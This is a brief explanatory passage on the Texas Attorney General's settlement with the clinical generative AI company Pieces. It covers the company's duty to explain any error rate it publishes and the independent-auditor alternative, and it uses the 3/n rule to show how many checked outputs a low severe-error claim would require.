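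Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that for five years Pieces must disclose what any such measure means and how it calculated the result. Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor, and that it denied any wrongdoing. The settlement requires Pieces to explain a rate if it publishes one, but doesn't require it to publish one. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a claim of less than one severe error per 100,000 outputs would need about 300,000 checked outputs with no severe errors.
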